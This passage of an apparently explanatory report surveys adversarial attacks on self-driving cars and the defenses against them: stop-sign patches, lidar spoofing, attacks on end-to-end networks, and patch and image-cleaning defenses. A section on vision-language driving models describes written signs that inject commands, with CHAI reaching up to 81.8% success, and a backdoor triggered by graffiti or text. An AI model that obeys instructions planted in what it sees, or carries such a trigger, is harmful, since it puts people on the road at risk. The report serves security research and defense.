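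Remembering signs is sensible, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it. But a patch for hiding a sign then has to work whenever the car might detect the sign, because a single detection, even from far away, can be enough to store it. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, since the car has to detect it only once.

Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability *x*. The chance of success over the whole approach is

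$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

With ten chances, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign gets stored |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A frame-by-frame average would rate both attacks in the second row at 50%.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas in which success rates can vary with distance. They recalculated the success rates of the published hiding attacks at 25 to 35 mph, assuming the attacker knew the detector. The sticker attack fell from 57% of frames to an estimated 6.6% of approaches, FTE from 48% to 5.2%, and Zhao's attack from 87% to 45%. Against six detectors the attacks hadn't been built on, the average fell from 39% to 12.6%.

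The calculation also reverses the ranking of Zhao's two attacks. When the attacker knew the detector, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the appearing attack if each frame was judged separately. With memory included, the estimates are 45% for hiding and 88% for appearing. On unfamiliar detectors, they are 12% and 64%.

If fake signs are this easy to plant, some of researchers' refinements to them make little difference. For example, Zhao's team combined a long-range pattern with a short-range one. This raised a fake sign's success rate per frame by 22 percentage points, but its estimated success rate over a car's whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

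These estimates depend heavily on assuming that the moments are independent. If glare or the angle of the sign makes a patch work for a whole approach or not at all, a 50% attack succeeds half the time, whether it hides a sign or fakes one. The car tests look more like this, since every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. The true difference between hiding and faking is probably large, but smaller than in the table.

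Memory doesn't fully explain why attacks fail on real cars either. The car without memory resisted all six patches, and two patches fooled a car that had it. Simple differences between the manufacturers' networks and the research detectors may matter just as much.

The low test speed probably made it harder to hide the sign, too. The cars drove at 5 mph, the limit on the car park roof, and took 22 seconds to cover the roughly 50 metres to the sign. At 35 mph, that would take about three seconds. If a patch has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sign stays hidden throughout the slow approach 10% of the time and throughout the fast one 73% of the time. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed.

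The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the high figures for fake signs are still only calculations. They also did not determine what happens when a patch changes one sign into another. If the car reads a speed limit sign as 25 from far away and 45 close up, the result depends on whether it keeps the first reading or replaces it.

### From an altered scene to a crash

Stop-sign attacks are difficult because the car has many chances to get a single decision right. In lane centring, errors add up from frame to frame. This probably helps explain why stickers worked on a real Tesla, while most stop-sign patches have no effect on a whole system.

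For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues collected attacks that led to a failure of the whole vehicle. They started with 9,748 papers published between January 2017 and January 2024 and kept 21, of which 18 concerned cars and three drones. They excluded studies that tested only a network or used only recorded video.

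For each attack, they traced the steps from the altered input to the vehicle's behaviour. Some examples:

| What the attacker changes | What the software gets wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a pattern disguised as an advert on the back of a lorry | Misses the lorry or places it too far away | Follows too closely and may hit it |
| Shines a laser at the camera, adding a coloured stripe | Misreads the colour of a traffic light | Ignores the signal |
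| Places a specially shaped traffic cone on the road | Misses the cone with both camera and lidar | Hits the cone |
| Projects a picture of a person onto the road | Detects a pedestrian | Reacts as if the person were real |
| Installs malware that alters the tracked objects | Shows a car in the next lane moving across | Brakes hard |

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues divide these chains into two types. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an error because of what it will make the car do. For example, painted lines that bend left where the road bends right are meant to send the car off the left side. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes whatever errors they can and waits to see what the car does. One such attack, SlowTrack, floods the software with false boxes to delay it, and reportedly caused crashes 95% of the time. That figure calls for caution because the re-test by Monteuuis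 and colleagues found that similar attacks barely slow a detector on a graphics processor.

Targeted attacks are generally more effective, but they require more knowledge of the car. SysAdv, for example, uses the car's braking distance to determine where the patch has to work.

Most of the 21 attacks require full knowledge of the network, and only four treat it as a black box. Most require little knowledge of the rest of the car, so Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that manufacturers shouldn't rely on keeping the system's design secret. That is sound advice, but keeping the network itself secret still seems to help. The patches in the tests on real cars were made using public detectors, and nearly all of them failed.

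The team left out studies that reported no failure of the vehicle, so readers can't tell from the collection how often attacks succeed. The collection shows that researchers have tested few of the possible outcomes. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, and only one reported a crash with a pedestrian. The team also found little research into why some errors spread through the system and others don't.

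### Has anyone done this on a public road?

Neither Shen's survey nor the 2026 taxonomy includes a confirmed case of a malicious attack on a car's perception in public traffic. Both describe attacks that researchers carried out in simulators, on closed sites or with their own vehicles. The crashes described in earlier sections, including those in fog and glare and the one that killed Elaine Herzberg, had no known attacker.

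This is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because academic surveys cover papers rather than police reports, and an attack might leave little trace. The car's log would show a missed stop sign, which also happens without an attacker. To detect an attack, investigators would have to suspect the sign and examine it before anyone cleaned or replaced it.

Still, such attacks might be rare because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a bag or remove it, which also works on human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were a real obstruction, so the protesters didn't have to trick a network.

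### What each kind of test can show

A simulator is the only practical place to run hundreds of crashes, or to change one setting and keep everything else the same. Simulator tests have shown that the result of a stop-sign attack can depend on the braking limit. But a simulated camera image may not affect a detector the way a real one does.

Shen and colleagues checked this by driving past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph on a closed road and comparing the detector's confidence with its confidence in a simulated drive. The average correlation was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. They consider this good enough for security tests, but it means the simulated drive accounts for only about 56% of the variation in the detector's confidence on the real drives. Confidence also tends to change with distance in both settings, which would produce some correlation even if the simulator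 handled the patch badly. They compared only the detector's output, so they didn't test whether the simulated car would brake like a real one.

Some newer platforms combine simulation with hardware. *MetAdv* (2025) describes one that includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and can send commands from a simulated drive to a physical vehicle. Tests can then include a real vehicle's delays and limits without putting anyone in front of it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also argues for closed-loop tests on hardware, citing the 2023 stop-sign results as a reason.

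Tests on a closed track use a real camera, tyres and light. One success there proves that an attack is possible, as the Tesla test did for false lane lines. But a few runs at one site can't show how often the attack would work elsewhere, and researchers can't safely try the most dangerous cases, such as hiding a pedestrian from a car travelling at 35 mph.

Cars on sale are the best evidence of what the public is exposed to, because they include whatever memory, filters and maps the manufacturer has added. But they are also the hardest to learn from, because when a patch fails to fool the car, outsiders can't tell whether the detector resisted it or a later stage corrected the error. A software update can also make the result out of date. The car's display is an imperfect guide, because the car might show a sign without braking for it, or brake for one it doesn't show.

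The 2023 study tested patched stop signs at 30 mph only in simulation. In the tests on real cars, a person drove at 5 mph. The obvious next test is to send a car that brakes for stop signs by itself towards a patched one at 30 mph on a closed road.

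## What changes when one network does the whole job?

Most of the stop-sign attacks failed because of software that came after the detector, such as a tracker with a miss limit or a memory that stored the sign. An end-to-end model may have neither, so those results don't carry over directly. But few companies describe their system as a single network. Most designs keep some of the old stages, and the stages they keep affect how the car fails and how easily engineers can find out why.

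### Training the stages together

In the classic design, developers train each module on its own labels, so the detector's loss contains nothing about the car's path. Joint training adds a loss for the planned path, and adjusts the perception weights to reduce that loss too:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial q} \cdot \frac{\partial q}{\partial \theta}$$

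Here *θ* stands for the perception weights and *q* for the numbers that perception passes to the planner. The first factor measures how a change in those numbers affects the loss for the path, and the second measures how a change in the weights affects the numbers.

This calculation doesn't work if perception passes on only a finished list of objects. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.20 and the threshold is 0.25. Raising her score to 0.21 leaves her off the list and the path unchanged, so the derivative is zero and provides no signal for adjusting the score in training. Jointly trained networks therefore pass on queries or feature maps, which change smoothly.

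The best-known example is UniAD, a research model from 2023. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point because it organised every earlier task around the final plan. UniAD has separate parts, connected by queries, for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movement, predicting which ground will be occupied, and planning. Its developers trained the tracking and mapping parts first, then all the parts together.

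People can still inspect UniAD's objects and maps, and planning uses the occupancy prediction directly. After the planner proposes a path, a further step moves the path away from ground that the network predicts will be occupied. But UniAD's published tests used only recorded drives, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out, so they couldn't show how its errors would build up on the road.

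Joint training seems to improve planning somewhat. In an experiment with the model *UniTeD* (2026), moving from separate to joint perception and planning raised its PDMS score by 2.8 points. PDMS runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The test covers only a few seconds of driving, and other road users don't react to the car.

### Networks that output a path directly

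Other networks go from sensor data to a path without first producing a list of objects. The simplest way to train one is to show it recorded drives and penalise the distance between its path and the human driver's. But if half the drivers in the recordings passed an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right, the path with the lowest average squared error goes straight into the obstacle.

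Newer designs such as VADv2 and DiffusionDrive can treat left and right as separate options instead of averaging them. VADv2 learns a probability for each path in a large fixed set, and DiffusionDrive starts from typical paths and refines them by removing noise, according to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Many of these networks still use boxes and segmentation as training aids. Transfuser, a research model that combines cameras and lidar, compresses the scene into 512 numbers and predicts a series of points for the car to drive through. During training it also predicts depth, pixel labels and vehicle boxes, which helps it learn to encode the scene properly in those 512 numbers. It doesn't need these extra outputs to drive. Some recent research models don't use them even in training and instead learn by predicting how the scene will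 change.

Another weakness of recorded drives is that they contain few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because human drivers rarely do it. Openpilot's developers therefore train the driving network in simulation. Their older, hand-coded simulator could reproduce only small changes in speed, and the network sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the simulated images. For *openpilot 0.11*, they replaced that simulator with a world model, a network that predicts the next camera frame from the previous frames and the car's action. They trained the world model on 2.5 million minutes of video, nearly five years of continuous driving. They then trained a much smaller driving network inside it, deliberately adding errors and delays to the car's steering and speed.

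### Models that also produce text

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens, the units language models use to process text, and can answer questions about the image in words. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path or a driving command. Developers usually start with a general model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on driving data. They hope the model's general knowledge will help with situations that are rare in driving recordings.

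Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super is a large open example, with 32 billion parameters. Its outputs include a path, a high-level action such as "yield", and a written explanation of what caused the decision, according to Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The model can also locate the objects it mentions in the image, so boxes still serve partly as supporting evidence for the explanation.

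Speed is a problem for models of this size. If a model takes one second to answer, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Nvidia suggests using the 32-billion-parameter model as an offline teacher for smaller models that fit in a car. Waymo runs a vision-language model alongside a faster network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The fast network might find enough room to pass, while the language model could signal that the car should turn round.

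A written explanation can help engineers debug a model, but it doesn't prove why the car acted as it did. The model may have learned to write plausible reasons and to choose good paths without the reasons determining the path. Engineers can check for this by changing the relevant object in the scene and testing whether the explanation and the path change together.

### What the companies say they use

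Tesla describes the purest end-to-end design of the large companies. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, its head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), describes one large network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. He wrote in an earlier post, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs."

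The network can still detect vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and produce text. Elluswamy presents these as extra outputs for diagnosing errors, and says they can also act as reasoning steps that help produce the right action. It isn't clear from this how much the car's path depends on them.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving in November 2026. The network grew from about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters, according to 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). Training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the network gets a reward for good driving rather than an example to copy. Tesla's release notes from June, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage.

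The new version's display, Reality View, shows live AI-generated video of the car from above. The video might include a pedestrian the driving network has ignored, or omit one the car is braking for, so it is weaker evidence about the car's decisions than it appears to be.

Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but has not given a starting figure (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites an outside estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which would imply about 2,000 miles before the improvement. Nobody outside the company can check either number without Tesla's data.

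Tesla's undated *AI & Robotics* page, however, still describes 48 networks, including some for segmentation, object detection and depth. The page is probably out of date, but "one network" could also be a loose name for many parts that Tesla trains together.

Waymo also trains its system end to end, but the later stages use explicit outputs (objects, their properties and a map of the road) as well as learned features. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) argues for fewer and larger models but against relying on a single black box. A separate validation layer, which also uses AI, checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. Neither of Waymo's two posts gives the size of its models or how often the layer rejects a path.

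Nvidia sells carmakers a system that runs an end-to-end model alongside a classical perception and planning system. The end-to-end model does the main driving, and the classical system provides safety limits. Nvidia says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this arrangement. Nvidia's product page describes the classical system as safety-certified but doesn't explain how the car resolves conflicts between the two.

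Openpilot's learned driving policy, which no longer uses detected lane lines, is the easiest of these systems to inspect because its code is public. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also favours end-to-end learning. In 2024 it demonstrated LINGO-2, a model that produced a driving path and an English commentary. The model isn't public, so outsiders can't test how closely the commentary matches the reasons for the path.

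### Blur, stripes and false objects

A joint network may respond to an attack differently from a chain of modules, so it needs its own closed-loop tests, but few exist. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²* that earlier attacks on end-to-end models mostly assumed full access to the network, and used either recorded drives or a simple model on a road without traffic.

Sahu and colleagues tested two research models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both combine camera and lidar data, but Interfuser outputs a map of nearby objects and information about traffic rules as well as a path. A safety controller uses these outputs to limit the final steering, throttle and brake commands.

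The attacks changed only the camera images, not the data from the lidar or other sensors. One blurred the images, imitating the effect of sound on the camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips, imitating electromagnetic interference. The third made small pixel changes that had been designed on other models to make detectors report objects that weren't there. All three were black-box attacks, and none was designed to cause a particular wrong manoeuvre.

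The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. The table shows their scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, with the stronger settings for the strips and false objects.

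| Change to the images | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Coloured strips | 0.3 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| False objects | 5 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

The worst scores were more than 99% below normal, but they came from very different failures. With constant blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. With constant coloured strips, it got stuck after about three metres and hit nothing.

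The clearest pattern was that more frequent blur always did more damage. The other results are erratic. Coloured strips in every fourth frame didn't affect Transfuser's score, while strips in every eleventh frame led to three collisions. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the nine combinations of strip strength and frequency, higher than its score with clean images. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important. Chance differences in traffic probably matter too.

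All the tests used the same 1,130-metre route, probably with one run per setting, since the violation counts are whole numbers. One collision with a vehicle takes 40 points off the score, so many of the differences in the table could come from a single unlucky encounter. There is strong evidence that constant, heavy blur disables both models, but much weaker evidence for how much damage an occasional distortion does.

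Interfuser held up better overall, which Sahu and colleagues credit to its safety controller. But the controller is so cautious that, even without an attack, Interfuser made too many unnecessary stops and ran out of time after 74% of the route. The controller also depends on an object map that the network makes from the same damaged images, which may be why Interfuser still failed under constant blur.

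### A detector that knows three attacks

Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a small network that detects attacks from the camera images. It takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two consecutive moments and reduces each to 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two moments. A final step labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

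AD² doesn't need boxes or any other output from inside the driving model, so developers could add it to a system that doesn't produce them. After training on 11,210 samples from one simulated route, it correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples from another. CyberDet, an older detector with about 20 times as many parameters, got 98.1% right. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor.

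The perfect score covers only the three attacks that were also used in training. Two methods that learned only what normal images look like got about 40% right and labelled almost every clean sample as an attack. They separated out the blur but not the false objects. AD² might do as badly on a fourth kind of attack, which the study didn't test.

Even with zero false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds. Real fog, glare and dirt could cause more, since they also blur or discolour images.

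The attackers in the study knew nothing about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it with sound or radio waves would require impractically precise signals. That is plausible for those attacks, but someone who can alter the pixels directly has much finer control. A car that detects an attack also still has to respond safely while receiving images it can't trust. The team didn't connect AD² to the driving models, so nobody knows how many of the crashes it would have prevented.

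### Signs that a model can read

An attacker can exploit a vision-language model's ability to read. The model receives the developers' instructions and the camera image as tokens in the same sequence and has learned to follow written instructions. If a sign in the scene contains a command, the model may treat it as an instruction. An ordinary stop-sign detector can't make this mistake, because it outputs only the classes it has learned.

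In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested misleading written signs with CHAI, a method that searches for wording and an appearance that make a model likely to follow a sign. On driving images from a public dataset, the signs changed the model's decision in up to 81.8% of attempts. The team used general-purpose models and asked them to choose an action, so the result doesn't show that a commercially sold car would follow such a sign. Unlike most adversarial patches, the signs are readable, so a passer-by might notice that something is wrong.

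An attacker can also use patterns with no readable text. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) targets the part of the model that turns an image into features for the language model. The pattern makes those features as different as possible from those of the unaltered scene. It caused wrong driving commands in several models and from varied viewpoints, and scored 30% better than earlier attacks on the study's own measures. That gain doesn't show how often a car would crash, and a wrong command in a single scene is closer to component-level than system-level success for the attack.

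*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares camera-only systems under patch attacks in closed-loop CARLA tests. Such comparisons matter because researchers have proposed more than 20 designs with different image encoders and language models. As with ordinary detectors, a patch that works on one may do little to another.

Attackers can also compromise the network through its training data. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by graffiti and by text in different languages. Language adds possible triggers, which makes it harder for a developer to search for them.

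The harm a misleading sign can do depends on what the language model controls. If the model outputs the path, the sign could directly change where the car goes. In Waymo's design, the language model contributes hints while a faster network handles immediate reactions, so a false hint seems more likely to cause a needless detour or stop than a swerve.

### Keeping uncertainty, losing checkpoints

The strongest technical argument for a joint network is that it can keep information that a detector's threshold would discard. If a pedestrian half hidden by a van gets a low score, the features behind that score can still reach the planner, which can learn to slow the car slightly in response. Elluswamy makes a similar case against modules, arguing that one part of the system should be able to account for errors in another, and that developers struggle to do this with explicit probabilities.

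He also gives an example of a rule that would make driving worse. A Tesla drove around a large puddle by using the oncoming lane, which was visibly empty. A strict ban on entering that lane would have sent the car through the water. A network trained on human driving can learn such exceptions without a programmer listing them.

But a network that can keep uncertainty won't necessarily use it well. If half-hidden pedestrians rarely step out in the training data, the network may learn to ignore them. In a modular system, an engineer could lower the detection threshold for pedestrians near parked vans and measure the effect. In a joint network, the same fix requires finding more examples and retraining, which may change how the car behaves elsewhere. Elluswamy proposes training a sufficiently large network on all the difficult cases at once. That could work, but confirming it takes a very large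 set of tests.

A single network can also have a shorter memory. A modular car can store a stop sign until it drives past, while openpilot's driving network receives only the last two seconds of images. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in that time, and the network has no images from before then. An attacker therefore only has to hide an object for roughly the last two seconds before the car must react, even if earlier images showed it. Networks with a longer history would be harder to fool this way. Elluswamy used 30 seconds as an example in his talk, but did not say that Tesla's cars use that figure.

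Crashes also become harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber crash from the software's list of labels and forecasts. A network that outputs only steering and acceleration would leave no such list. Adding outputs for debugging helps, but the car may detect a pedestrian in one of them and still choose a path that doesn't account for her.

If the network doesn't output an explicit list of objects, engineers also lose the efficient simulator tests that insert errors directly into that list. Waymo's stated reasons for keeping such outputs include efficient simulation and checking the car's path while it drives.

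Tesla and Waymo therefore disagree less about joint training than about whether a separate system should be able to overrule the trained network. An independent check helps only if it detects the hazard. Waymo described its validation layer four months before one of its cars drove into the flooded road.

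## Which protections work, and do extra sensors help?

Waymo's validation layer checks a path after most of the other software has finished. Developers can also add protection earlier, starting with the camera image. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, 115 of them about defenses. They argue that a defense for a vehicle must work in real time, cope with new attacks, let engineers see why it acted and run on limited hardware.

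A defense also has to work against an attacker who knows about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes a pattern to get past both the defense and the detector. A defense tested only on attacks that predate it can look stronger than it is.

### Cleaning the image

The simplest protection alters each frame before it reaches the detector, in the hope of damaging the attacker's pattern more than the scene. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, so a pixel of 255 surrounded by values near 50 becomes about 50. Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels, which erases very small changes. Randomisation resizes or shifts the image, or adds noise, by amounts the attacker can't predict. A diffusion model can regenerate the whole frame, alternating between removing noise and pulling the result back towards the original picture.

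*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares all four methods and two ways of retraining the network. The researchers tested attacks on two tasks. They altered the pixels of the car ahead in recorded driving video, which openpilot's network used to estimate the distance to that car. They also attacked stop sign detection in still pictures, using a YOLOv8 model they had set up to detect only stop signs.

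The team used random noise as a baseline. They also used FGSM, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and Auto-PGD, which repeats such steps and adjusts their size. For distance, they added CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame. For signs, they added the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues and, in some tests, SimBA, a black-box method.

Without a defense, the distance attacks worked best at close range, where the car ahead fills more of the image. Within 20 metres, random noise made the car seem an average of 0.3 metres too far away, compared with 18 metres for FGSM, 30 for CAP-Attack and 34 for Auto-PGD. Under Auto-PGD, a car 15 metres ahead would appear almost 50 metres away, and a cruise control that relied on this estimate might speed up to close the gap. Beyond 20 metres, the three attacks caused errors of 4 to 8 metres.

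On stop signs, random noise lowered mAP to 70% and FGSM lowered it to 73%, but Auto-PGD, normally much stronger than either, left it at 95%. The attacks may not have been equally well tuned, so the stop-sign results are weaker evidence of what a serious attacker could do.

The table shows how well the defenses worked. The distance errors are averages in metres under Auto-PGD, and a negative error means that the car ahead appeared closer than it was.

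| Defense | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Sign mAP, FGSM | Sign mAP, stickers | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 73% | 89% | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | 85% | 90% | about 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 | 0.9 | 74% | 89% | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | 76% | 87% | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 | 98% | 94% | 1–2 s |
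| Training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | 89% | 82% | none |
| Contrastive learning (trained on Auto-PGD images) | not tested | not tested | 80% | 90% | none |

Randomisation appears to work well at close range, but most of the error that remained came from the defence itself. That error was about the same under every attack, and was 4.5 metres even under random noise, which had hardly affected the undefended network. Randomisation also made a car 70 metres ahead seem less than 50 metres away, which could cause needless braking.

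Median blurring helped with changes to scattered pixels but barely helped with stickers. A sticker covers many neighbouring pixels, so the median inside it is still the sticker's colour.

The diffusion model did best overall, but it takes one to two seconds per image, which is far too slow when openpilot has only 50 milliseconds between frames. Even simple image processing takes 20 milliseconds, a large part of that time.

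Chen and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about a fixed blur can apply it while optimising the pattern. Randomisation is harder to plan for, but the attacker can average over many random versions of the image, much as patch designers already do with distances and angles.

### Finding and removing a patch

Other defenses look for the patch and blank it out or repaint it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these defenses, plus two with mathematical guarantees, against 94 patches meant to hide people from a detector or make it detect people who weren't there. They used ordinary photographs rather than driving footage.

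Across 11 detectors, the hiding patches cut the average precision for people to a mean of 31%. NutNet, which looks for regions unlike those in ordinary pictures, raised it to 77% and took 71 milliseconds per image, about the length of two frames at 30 frames a second. A defense called PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image.

PAD had a worse problem in photographs of printed patches. It often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. A car with that fault could miss a pedestrian even when nobody was attacking it.

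Natural-looking patches were harder to remove. The six defenses that the team examined most closely raised average precision by at most 13 points against them, and one lowered it by 6 points. But these patches did much less damage to begin with, leaving average precision above 70%, so making a patch blend in seems to weaken the attack somewhat.

Adaptive attacks easily defeated SAC, the fastest of the defenses, but PAD held up. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, because attackers struggle to calculate how a change to the patch would affect the model's output. This kind of protection may be unreliable. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defenses and found that seven depended on making this kind of calculation difficult. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

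### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. It combines the attacker's problem with the developer's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training picture *x*, the program searches the allowed changes *S* for the one that raises the loss *L* most, then adjusts the parameters *θ* to lower the loss on that altered picture. Training takes several times as long, but the finished network runs at normal speed.

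In the openpilot study, training on a mixture of attacks cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 5.8 metres. Chen and colleagues warn that this training reduces accuracy at long range, where the same network placed cars 43 metres too close on average. But that figure comes only from the test with random noise, the weakest attack. The long-range error was less than 1.5 metres under the three stronger attacks, so the 43 metres may be a fluke or a mistake.

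The choice of training examples strongly affected sign detection. A network trained only on stickers scored 41% under FGSM, compared with 73% for the undefended network. It had apparently learned to handle stickers at the expense of everything else. Mixed training avoided this problem. It still lowered mAP under stickers from 89% to 82%, although the network found slightly more of the signs.

Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, while keeping the features of different pictures apart, in the hope that small changes will then matter less. Chen and colleagues tried it only on signs and describe the gains as modest. The gains may be even less useful for a car, because under FGSM the share of signs found fell from 61% to between 52% and 59%, even though mAP rose from 73% to between 76% and 80%.

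The retrained networks were tested on stored attack images, not on new ones computed against each network. Mądry and colleagues' experiments on small photographs better show what an informed attacker can do. Under white-box attack, an ordinary network classified almost no pictures correctly, while the network they trained to resist attack classified 46% correctly. But the training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95% to 87%. It also protected only against tiny changes to every pixel, so a patch may still fool a network trained this way.

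### Patch defenses with a guarantee

A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it for a given object or image. As *CertMask* (2025) explains, the proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a defense against hiding attacks, in which a patch makes a detector miss an object. The software draws a line across the image, blanks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. It repeats this with many vertical and horizontal lines, then merges the boxes and removes duplicates. If the patch lies entirely on the blanked side, it can't affect the result of that run.

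Suppose a patch is on a bin to the left of a pedestrian. A line between the two removes the patch and leaves all of her visible to the detector. If the patch is on her coat, every line that removes it also removes part of her. The guarantee then holds only if the detector recognises what remains, which is less likely when she is far away and covers few pixels.

With 30 lines in each direction and two halves per line, the detector has to process 120 extra views per frame. At 10 milliseconds each, they add 1.2 seconds unless the hardware can process many at once.

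In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one patch, ObjectSeeker, a certified defense, raised YOLOv3's average precision for people from 32% to 69%. NutNet and PAD, which have no guarantee, reached 87%. A certified defense may therefore do worse against the attacks in a benchmark, but a cleverer patch can't undo its guarantee. That guarantee only covers patches up to a certain size and number, and an attacker on a street could put up a larger poster or several of them. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises exponentially with the number of patches.

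Some certified methods only raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, HiCert, which is guaranteed to flag every harmful patched version of the images it certifies. HiCert can also certify some images that earlier methods could not, such as those the network already mislabels.

### Attacks on lidar

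Many of the checks against physics were designed for lidar, which attackers can fool in ways that have no close parallel in a camera. A lidar works out distance from the time *t* that a laser pulse takes to return:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds came from 30 metres away. If an attacker's own pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may record an object at 15 metres.

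*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes three types of attack. False laser pulses can add a fake object, or displace the real echoes and make a real object disappear. An attacker can also build an object whose shape the lidar's detector fails to recognise. The paper assumes that the laser equipment reaches only one lidar and covers a narrow angle, while a specially shaped object could fool several lidars at once.

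The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) exploits a lidar's minimum range. The sensor discards echoes that seem to come from closer than this range, so an attacker can use a laser to replace a real echo with a false one that the sensor will discard. The attacker has to synchronise the laser with the lidar's scan.

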